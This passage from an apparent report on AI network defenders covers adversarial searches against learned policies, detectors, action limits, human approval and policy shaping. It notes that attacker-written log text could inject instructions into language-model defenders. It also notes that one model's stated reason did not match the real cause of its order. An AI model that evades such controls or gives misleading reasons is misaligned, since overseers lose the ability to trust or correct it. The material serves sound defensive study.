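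| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score after the search | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | -202.34 | -2083.68 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | -132.63 | -849.85 | 717 | 541% |
| Another version of H-MARL | -940.87 | -2241.72 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL, a simpler team of five agents | -171.09 | -1716.73 | 1,546 | 903% |
| Cyberwheel's own defender | 4574.59 | 35.70 | 4,539 | 99% |

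Masukawa and colleagues summarise the four CAGE 4 results as an average drop of 628%. This figure is misleading because each percentage is the points lost divided by the defender's original penalty, so a moderate loss can produce a large percentage if that penalty was small. The weaker version of H-MARL lost almost twice as many points as H-MARL Expert but contributes only a quarter as much to the average. The four defenders' total penalty rose by 376%. Their ranking is the same before and after the search, and H-MARL Expert still leads by more than 850 points.

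The 99% drop in Cyberwheel has a different meaning because scores there are positive and the defender earns points when the attacker falls for a decoy. The new attacker learned to avoid decoys, which takes away the defender's main source of points but does not necessarily put more real servers out of action. The result does show that this defender's score depends on the attacker falling for decoys.

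### What a search can miss

The largest loss a search finds is only a lower bound, since a better search might find a larger one. Masukawa and colleagues also trained attackers with ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO). In Cyberwheel, the PPO attacker did more damage than the language model, lowering the defender's score to -66.35. In CAGE 4, it had over three times as many simulator steps as the language model but lowered KEEP's score by only 109 points. A tester who relied on PPO alone would have missed most of the 1,881-point loss that the language model's search found.

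In a side experiment without the step that repairs faulty code, one of three training runs lowered H-MARL Expert's score to -1,358, so the language model's result for that defender is not the worst case either.

Training the planner mattered more against KEEP than against H-MARL Expert. An untrained planner lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 465 points, about two-thirds of the loss in the table, but lowered KEEP's by only 296 points, about a sixth of its loss. These figures leave out the untrained planner's failed programs, so they overstate how well it did.

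### Similar damage without a search

Rice and colleagues built an attacker of similar strength by hand, called Wrecker, which they also used in their supervision experiments. It has the same actions as the standard attacker and differs only in settings of the kind the *Trident* planner can change. Wrecker gains root faster, then explores less and disrupts more, and it tends to return to machines where it already has root.

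Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from -187.32 to -1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from -136.43 to -842.76, both about six times the usual penalty. H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against the attacker found by the language model search. KEEP's score fell far less against Wrecker than against the language model's attacker, but the comparison is imperfect because Masukawa and colleagues attacked a retrained KEEP over 500 episodes per run, while Rice and colleagues attacked the released version over 100.

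Milder versions of Wrecker help explain KEEP's loss. They all gain root at the same speed but differ in how strongly they prefer machines they already control.

| Attacker | Weight on machines where it has root | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No preference | -187 |
| Wrecker's actions only | No preference | -317 |
| Mild versions | 4% | -325 |
| | 16% | -539 |
| | 32% | -773 |
| | 48% | -928 |
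| Wrecker | 64% | -1,116 |

The change in actions alone lowered KEEP's score by 129 points. Adding the preference for machines already under control lowered it by another 799. KEEP therefore performs fairly well against a faster intruder but badly against one that keeps returning to the same machines. It carried out about 74 Restores per episode against Wrecker and 77 against the standard attacker, so it did not respond to the heavier damage by restoring more often. This may be because KEEP was penalised only slightly in training for leaving an intruder on a machine.

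Adding more scripted attackers to the test might not have revealed this. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight of the scripted attackers from *Trident*, most of which concentrate on one part of the network. Seven did less damage than the standard attacker, and the eighth did only 18 points more.

### How much of the loss was avoidable

A large loss does not by itself show that a policy is brittle, because a stronger attacker hurts any defender. Game theorists separate the two effects with a quantity called *exploitability*, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses for programs that play the board game Go. If L(d, a) is the average penalty of defender d against attacker a, then

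exploitability of d = max_a L(d, a) − min_d′ max_a L(d′, a)

The first term is the defender's penalty against the attacker that hurts it most. The second is the penalty the best possible defender would receive against its own worst attacker. A search gives a lower bound on the first term but no information about the second, which nobody knows for CAGE 4.

For a rough comparison, Rice and colleagues wrote a rule, described in their appendix, that uses the true state to restore any machine the attacker controls, at most once every 30 steps per machine. Against Wrecker, this rule scores -274.88. CAGE 4 scores cannot rise above zero, so switching from the standard attacker to Wrecker can have lowered the rule's score by at most 275 points. The same switch lowered KEEP's score by 928 points and H-MARL Expert's by 706. The rule issued about 74 Restores per episode, as many as KEEP carried out,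 so its advantage came from choosing better targets and timing.

A defender with perfect information could have avoided at least 841 of KEEP's 1,116 penalty points and at least 568 of H-MARL Expert's 843. A better rule might avoid more. No real defender knows the true state, and H-MARL Expert doesn't either, so comparing its score with KEEP's helps show how much KEEP could have avoided with ordinary observations.

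| Part of KEEP's penalty against Wrecker | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by the perfect-information rule's own penalty | 275 | 25% |
| Avoided by the rule but not by H-MARL Expert | 568 | 51% |
| Avoided by H-MARL Expert | 273 | 24% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of a weakness in KEEP's policy, although about 33 of those points are the penalty for KEEP's extra Restores. The middle row could reflect poor policies, missing information or both.

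Two supervised runs suggest that a supervisor's effect depends heavily on the information it has. In each, a scripted supervisor could order KEEP's agents to perform up to 77 Restores per episode. A supervisor with access to the true state improved KEEP's score by 241 points, to -874.27. One with only the agents' observations improved it by 35 points, to -1080.73, which chance could explain. Most alert flags were wrong, as they were against the standard attacker, and they marked a machine for only 48% of the time the attacker controlled it.

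This comparison can't show how much of the 568 points depended on information that no real defender has. Neither supervisor waited for the agents to be free, so many orders never ran. When the supervisor with the true state did wait, KEEP's score rose to -327.54, but Rice and colleagues report no matching run for the supervisor with only observations. A more sophisticated policy might also get more out of the same alerts.

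Another way to tell a weak defender from a strong attacker is to test the attacker against other opponents. The learned adversaries in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* beat KataGo, a program that defeats human professionals, but lose to most amateurs. They win by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

A tester could run a similar check on network defenders by testing each attacker against defenders it did not train against. If only the original target does badly, the weakness is probably specific to that target. *Trident* reports results for each trained attacker only against its own target, and nobody has tested a perfect-information rule against those attackers. Wrecker increased the penalties of two very different defenders by about the same factor, which suggests either a strong attacker or a weakness that both defenders share.

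### Training against attackers that adapt

The natural response to these results is to train defenders against attackers that also learn. McFadden and colleagues recommend updating both sides in turn or at the same time, then testing the defender against strategies it has never seen. Masukawa and colleagues propose similar training but leave it to future work.

The *double oracle* method does this systematically, as *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains. Each side starts with a short list of policies, and the program repeats three steps:

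1. Find an equilibrium between the two lists. This is a pair of random mixtures such that neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone.
2. For each side, look for the policy that does best against the other side's mixture.
3. Add any improvement to the list and start again. Stop when neither side can improve.

The MiniCAGE results of McFadden and colleagues can illustrate these steps. The table shows average penalties, so lower is better for the defender.

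| Defender trained on | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 19.0 | 104.1 |
| Meander | 79.0 | 61.0 |
| Both | 40.2 | 79.2 |

Suppose the defender's list contains only the two policies that were each trained on a single attacker. In equilibrium, the defender uses the Meander-trained policy in 83% of episodes and the B-line-trained one in the rest, for an average penalty of 68.5 against either attacker. The attacker plays B-line in 42% of episodes and Meander in the rest. The policy trained on both attackers would average a penalty of only 62.9 against that mixture, so the program adds it to the list. The new equilibrium lowers the penalty to 66.7, whereas using any single policy alone risks a penalty of at least 79. The program would then search for an attacker that raises the penalty above 66.7. The confidence intervals are too wide to justify using these exact mixtures.

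If the program always finds the best response, the process ends in an equilibrium of the full game, and the resulting defender has zero exploitability. In a large network, computing an exact best response is intractable, so programs approximate it with reinforcement learning. A double oracle program that relied on a weak attacker, such as the PPO attacker in CAGE 4, could stop too early, with a defender that an attacker found by a better search would still defeat.

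Researchers have recently tried to improve the approximation. *CyGym* (2025) uses a guided search to choose among combinations of actions, since a player may act on any subset of the machines. The 2026 paper speeds up training by having a learned controller narrow the defender's options. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 so that attackers can train as well as defenders.

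The results so far are encouraging but limited. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports that defenders trained against a growing pool of attackers coped with an extended set of evolving ones, but its test is based on FlipIt, an abstract security game without a detailed network. Research on language models has produced similar results. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained against attackers that learned alongside them became more resistant to malicious instructions than models trained against fixed attackers.

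A better defender design may also help, even without an adaptive attacker. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trained a CAGE 2 defender on Meander alone, and it scored -15.93 against B-line. A defender trained on B-line alone scored -20.76 against Meander. The MiniCAGE defenders in the table did far worse in the same two tests, although the setups differ. The paper used only these two scripts because designing an attacker is difficult.

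Training a defender against a damaging attacker does not guarantee much improvement against that attacker. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP policy against Wrecker in three separate runs. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, which are small compared with the 841-point gap between KEEP and the perfect-information rule. Against the version of Wrecker with a 32% preference, the policy improved in one run and got worse in two. Longer training might have helped, but missing information could also limit how much any training can improve the policy.

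This approach has a longer history in Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the adversaries of 2022 still beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which found new variants of the same basic attack. A network defender that beats every attacker from its own training could fail in the same way. Testers therefore need to run a new search against the finished policy, preferably with a different method from the one used in training.

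## Whether a defender can be trusted without full inspection

A new search for weaknesses in a finished policy can find some, but it can't show that none are left. No organisation will be able to fully inspect a neural network that defends a large computer network, if full inspection means knowing what the policy does in every situation it could meet. Organisations therefore have to decide how much inspection to require before a policy may act, and whether other safeguards can make up for what isn't inspected.

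### The case for requiring inspection

The argument rests on three premises:

- A defender that can isolate, restore or block machines can do serious harm, by acting wrongly or by failing to act.
- An attacker can influence which situation the defender faces.
- An average score reveals little about how the defender behaves in the situations an attacker would choose.

If all three hold, an organisation should examine the defender's behaviour in those situations before connecting it to a live network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar aim for Cyber Shield, its planned national system of AI agents that attack and defend. The first requirement listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* is reliable and explainable AI that organisations can use confidently in production.

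### People and playbooks can do harm too

Organisations already let analysts and fixed playbooks take servers offline, and nobody has inspected either in full. A learned policy can be run through thousands of attacks in a simulator, which is more testing than any analyst gets, since no employer can run one through 500. Anyone can read a playbook's rule, but its effect depends on how many alerts the network produces. In the Swedish cyber range trial, the simple hand-written rule took much of the network out of service.

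This is a good objection to demanding full inspection only of learned defenders, but it doesn't show that they deserve as much trust as an analyst. In the same trial, the human operators adapted to two different attackers, while the learned defender did not. An analyst can also answer for a bad decision.

Copies of a policy also share its faults. If forty organisations run the same defender, an attacker who finds one weakness can try to exploit it at all forty. Forty human analysts would probably not all make the same mistake.

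### Most attackers do not yet choose rare cases

Recent attacks give some reason to doubt that intruders will seek out a policy's weak spots. Many now use *agentic offensive frameworks*, software in which AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses these attacks exploit are new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists typical ones, such as default or leaked passwords and misconfigured infrastructure.

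These tools currently favour speed over stealth, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains, so they are likely to run into decoys and tripwires. They resemble B-line, the script that heads straight for its target, more than an intruder who stays inactive for fifty steps. Scores against scripted attackers may therefore be a fair guide to how a defender would handle these tools.

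In few attacks in late 2026 does the attacker choose the situation, but that could change quickly. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in the same article that skilled attackers used to focus only on valuable targets. Agents remove this limit because computing power is cheap, and they can search an organisation's custom applications and forgotten subdomains. A widely used defender would be an obvious thing for them to study. An organisation that installs a defender for several years should therefore plan for attackers who choose the situation.

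### Inspection is always partial

Partial inspection has found faults that average scores concealed. The KTH debugger showed a defender acting against ordinary clients after a long silence, and the CAGE 4 audit found orders that never ran. Every method of inspection still leaves some cases unexamined, but relying on the average score has the same limitation.

Partial inspection is most useful when it informs a decision about a specific permission. A defender that sometimes mistakes client traffic for an attack should not control the gateway, but letting it increase logging might be safe. An organisation can make that distinction without knowing everything about the defender's policy.

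### The cost of delay

Inspection takes time, and so does asking a person to approve each action. Help Net Security describes intrusions that go from first access to data theft within minutes, while Roth estimates that the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will give attackers the advantage in the near term because it shortens key stages of an attack.

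The importance of delay depends on the action. Let p be the probability that an intrusion is under way, C the cost of acting when there is none, and D the damage that an intruder does while a person decides. Assume that the action would stop the intruder and that the person always decides correctly. Acting immediately is then cheaper on average when (1 − p)C < pD, which gives

p > C/(C + D)

The table uses invented costs, with 1 for isolating a laptop and 1,000 for closing the gateway.

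| Damage during the delay | Laptop: act immediately if p exceeds | Gateway: act immediately if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (slow decision) | 0.1% | 50% |
| 50 (fast decision) | 2% | 95% |

The delay in waiting for a person to decide is a strong reason to let a defender isolate laptops automatically, even on weak evidence. It is a much weaker reason to let the defender close the gateway automatically, particularly if the organisation can get a decision from someone quickly.

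Speed alone also doesn't justify using a learned policy. A playbook can isolate a laptop just as quickly, so a learned defender is only worth using if its judgement is better. Security teams faced fast attacks long before agentic frameworks. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread entirely on its own to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

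### Ranking actions by risk

The main alternative to full inspection is to limit what the defender may do. In a September 2026 blog post, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, proposed a way to set such limits.

Chismon starts from the premise that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no clear state of success. This also makes reinforcement learning difficult, because it needs a score to optimise. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a failed defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it as long as the stakes are high and success is hard to measure.

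The NCSC framework uses five factors to assess the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies them to the two actions above. Its entries are illustrations and do not come from the NCSC.

| Factor | Isolate one laptop | Close the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Every outside user |
| Impact | Loss of network access | Loss of the whole public service |
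| Criticality | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | Good, if the laptop has no hidden role | Poor, if unlisted systems depend on the connection |
| Reversibility | Reconnection takes seconds, but unsaved work may be gone | Reopening takes seconds, but lost orders may not return |

Organisations would automate the lowest-risk tasks first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these often involve advising a person rather than acting directly on a system, such as summarising reports about new threats. A learned defender could likewise start by recommending responses for an analyst to carry out. The organisation could then assess the defender on its own network, at no risk to service, by comparing the recommendations with what the analyst did.

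In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs recommends approving whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each would need a clear owner for the affected system, a deterministic check and a tested way to undo the action. A person would still decide on changes with broad or uncertain effects. This would remove most of the delay for laptops while leaving decisions about the gateway to a person.

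Judging whether an action is reversible takes care, because an action that is easy to undo for users can still lose information. Rebooting a server clears the attacker's tools from memory, along with evidence that investigators may need. In the Swedish trial, an early version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's alerts, which the defender would have needed to decide when to reconnect the machine.

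### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

Chismon treats safe autonomous action as an unsolved problem. The difficulty is proving deterministically that an action is as low-risk as it looks. ITPro reports two examples of research that might help.

One approach is to use AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that the organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. A defender could then block any other route without cutting anyone off. But logs record only past connections. Suppose a supplier connects once every 90 days to submit accounts. A 30-day log has a two-in-three chance of missing that connection, and if it does, the defender would block the supplier the next time it connects. Longer logs help, but no log can contain an emergency connection that nobody has needed yet.

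Another approach is to have AI analyze a program's compiled code to find every network call it could make. This is closer to a proof because it would cover calls the program has never made. If the analysis showed that a payroll program never contacts a certain address, blocking that address could not directly interrupt payroll. But programs often read addresses from a settings file or receive them from another server, so the analysis would have to include those sources. A cautious analysis would list every call it could not rule out. This would make some harmless actions look risky, but that is safer than missing a harmful one.

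Both examples concern the organisation's systems, and neither requires understanding the neural network. If blocking a route is harmless in every case, the defender's reason for blocking it matters much less. This approach avoids the hardest part of inspection, but only for actions simple enough to prove harmless.

An action's risk also depends on how often the defender takes it. Isolating one laptop is a minor inconvenience, but doing the same to 400 in a minute would stop an office from working. Limits therefore have to cover the number of actions in a given period as well as each individual action.

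### A worked example with assumed costs

A test of 500 episodes with no wrong actions is consistent with a wrong action in up to 0.6% of episodes. We assume that each of those episodes contains one wrong action and that the costs are the same as before.

| Permitted action | Cost if wrong | Highest expected cost per episode | Clean episodes needed to lower it to 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 0.006 | 500 |
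| Close the gateway | 1,000 | 6 | 500,000 |

The same test result can be enough to justify one permission but not another. An organisation that would accept an expected loss of 0.006 per episode could let the defender isolate laptops now, but it would need a thousand times as many clean episodes before giving the defender control of the gateway.

The calculation assumes that real episodes resemble the simulated ones, which the trials on real software give good reason to doubt. It also leaves out attackers who deliberately provoke the wrong action. If an intruder can trigger a false isolation in half of all attempts, the expected loss per attempt rises to 0.5 for the laptop and 500 for the gateway. The 0.6% bound does not apply to such attacks, because it came from episodes in which nobody was trying to provoke the defender.

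A limit on actions still caps the damage in that case. If software outside the policy allows at most five laptop isolations an hour, an intruder can cause at most 5 units of damage an hour by provoking isolations, whatever the neural network does. But the intruder might use up the allowance with five false alarms and then start the real attack. An organisation could respond by alerting a person when the defender reaches its limit.

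Harm from failing to act is also missing. Suppose 2% of episodes contain an attack that only closing the gateway would stop, and that each such attack causes a loss of 5,000 if it succeeds. Forbidding the defender to close the gateway then adds an average loss of 100 per episode, far more than the 6 it saves. Allowing the action with human approval could avoid much of that loss if someone answers in time. A short list of permitted actions can therefore do more harm than it prevents, so an organisation needs to estimate the harm from failing to act as well as the harm from acting wrongly.

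### Detectors and fallback rules

A defender can also run alongside a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations, like the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. When the monitor detects one, control can pass to a person or a simpler rule.

Such a detector has to be very accurate to be useful, because it runs at every step. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, it would interrupt 63% of ordinary 100-step episodes. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.05% per step. Making a detector less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more unfamiliar situations.

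A detector for unfamiliar situations helps with only some edge cases. It may well flag a combination of alerts that never occurred in training, but not an attack that looks exactly like normal activity. An intruder who does nothing for fifty steps is an intermediate case, because each quiet step looks familiar and only a detector that checks the whole sequence could flag it.

Choosing a fallback is just as difficult. In the Swedish trial, waiting, the seemingly cautious option, did better than the best learned defender against one attacker and worse against the other. A detector that switched to waiting would therefore have helped against the first attacker and done harm against the second.

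An intruder who knows about the detector could also trigger it to replace the learned policy with the weaker fallback rule. Testers therefore have to search for attackers that can do damage when the policy, detector and fallback are all running together.

### Human approval

Human approval works best when requests are rare. KEEP restores a machine every six or seven steps on CAGE 4, so an analyst who had to approve each Restore would have little time to investigate each one.

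An analyst approving the defender's actions would see the same unreliable alerts as the defender. An analyst who only checked for an alert would have approved many of KEEP's unnecessary Restores. Approval is more useful if the analyst has information the defender lacks, for example from a phone call to the employee whose laptop is behaving oddly.

The system should also check that the evidence still holds before it acts on an approved request. A request that waits an hour for approval may be out of date, as some of the held orders in the audit's supervision experiment perhaps were.

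### Shaping a trained policy

An organisation may also want to change a policy's priorities without retraining it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, published a method for this in October. They start with a CAGE 2 defender that learned to maximise its reward and combine it with a second policy that favours what the operator cares about:

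π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

Here π_RL(a | o) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a after observation o, and π_align is the operator's policy. The weight α runs from 0, which leaves the trained policy unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the operator's policy. If the trained policy restores the database server with probability 2%, the operator's policy does so with probability 60%, and α is 0.5, the combined probability is 31%.

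The operator's policy uses predictors that score each action for its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mujtaba and colleagues link these goals to three added servers. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and front-end servers, and availability on all three. They removed these servers from the ordinary reward, so training did not directly reward the policy for protecting them. In the adaptive version, the program switches between the operator's policy and the trained policy during an attack, based on what the defender observes.

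They trained the defenders for 500,000 steps on a network of 16 machines and tested the method on networks of up to 61, which increased the number of possible actions from 178 to 673. Shaping worked across these sizes and against different attackers, while the usual alternative, adding the operator's goals to the training reward, collapsed on the larger networks. They found that the loss of ordinary reward is convex, so the first shift towards the operator's goals reduces ordinary reward only slightly and further shifts reduce it by progressively more.

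The benefit would probably be smaller in many organisations than in this set-up. Shaping has a lot to correct when a policy has learned to ignore the database server, but an organisation that valued the server would normally have included it in the reward.

The measure of success is also incomplete because it gives a defender credit for preventing or repairing an attack on one of the three servers, but none when the attacker never affects the server. A defender that stops the attacker among the workstations could therefore score lower than one that keeps letting it reach the database and then restores the server.

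Shaping changes how likely a defender is to take each action, but with α below 1 it does not rule any action out. Suppose that in some situation the trained policy has a 10% chance per step of closing the gateway, and the operator's policy never closes it. With α at 0.8, the shaped defender still has a 2% chance per step. If the situation lasts for 50 steps, the defender has a 64% chance of closing the gateway at least once.

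The adaptive version can hand full control to the operator's policy, but the switch depends on the defender's observations, so it may not happen if an exploit produces no alert. An action that must never run needs a hard rule that removes it from the list before the program draws one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC gives similar advice for AI agents in general, telling organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, because attackers can bypass them.

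### Defenders built on language models

A language model can be asked why it would isolate a server, which seems to solve part of the inspection problem. But in *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) use a language model only as a teacher and keep it out of the live defender. They argue that language models respond too slowly and create security risks of their own.

During training, the researchers' program records moments when an intrusion spreads to a new machine. It periodically describes some of these to the language model, which recommends an action for each machine, such as analysing or restoring it. When the defender later chooses a recommended action as an intrusion spreads, it receives a bonus of at most 0.01, which is small enough to limit the damage from bad advice. The researchers discard the language model after training.

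The table gives average scores at the end of training, compared with the same algorithm (PPO) without advice.

| Benchmark and attacker | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | -25.9 | -22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | -27.7 | -9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | -21.5 | -17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | -30.4 | -28.6 |

The advice improved all four averages, but each evaluation used only 20 episodes. Even if none of the 20 had contained a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The finished defender is also an ordinary neural network, which doesn't produce explanations for its actions. An examiner could read the advice, but the defender may have learned to follow it only in some situations.

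The objection that language models are too slow is weaker on a real network than in a simulator, because a model that answers in ten seconds is still fast if an intrusion takes minutes and a human decision takes an hour. The security risk is harder to dismiss. A CAGE 2 policy reads 52 bits, which an attacker can change only by scanning or exploiting machines. A language model that reads raw logs also reads text the attacker wrote, such as a file name or a web request, which could contain instructions meant to provoke a harmful action. Auditors would therefore have far more situations to inspect.

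Stated reasons help an examiner only if they match what caused the action. Some analysis orders from the language model that Castro and colleagues tested on CAGE 4 came with the explanation that an agent was still setting up a decoy, which is a reason to wait. The researchers had removed the option to wait, which probably explains these orders better than the stated reason does.

This is one episode with one model, so it can't show how often stated reasons differ from actual causes. An examiner could measure that by removing the stated reason and asking for a new decision. For example, if the model's explanation for isolating a server is a failed login, the examiner can delete the login from the record and run both versions several times, because the model's answers vary. If the model isolates the server just as often without the login, the login did not cause the decision. The examiner should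 also change details that the explanation left out, since the real cause may be among them.

Until someone has run such tests on a particular defender, the reasons it gives are a weak basis for approving its actions, and they could even make human approval less careful. In the driving study described earlier, fuller explanations made people more confident but no more accurate in their diagnoses. A fluent account of a false alarm could similarly mislead an analyst who has only a minute to decide.
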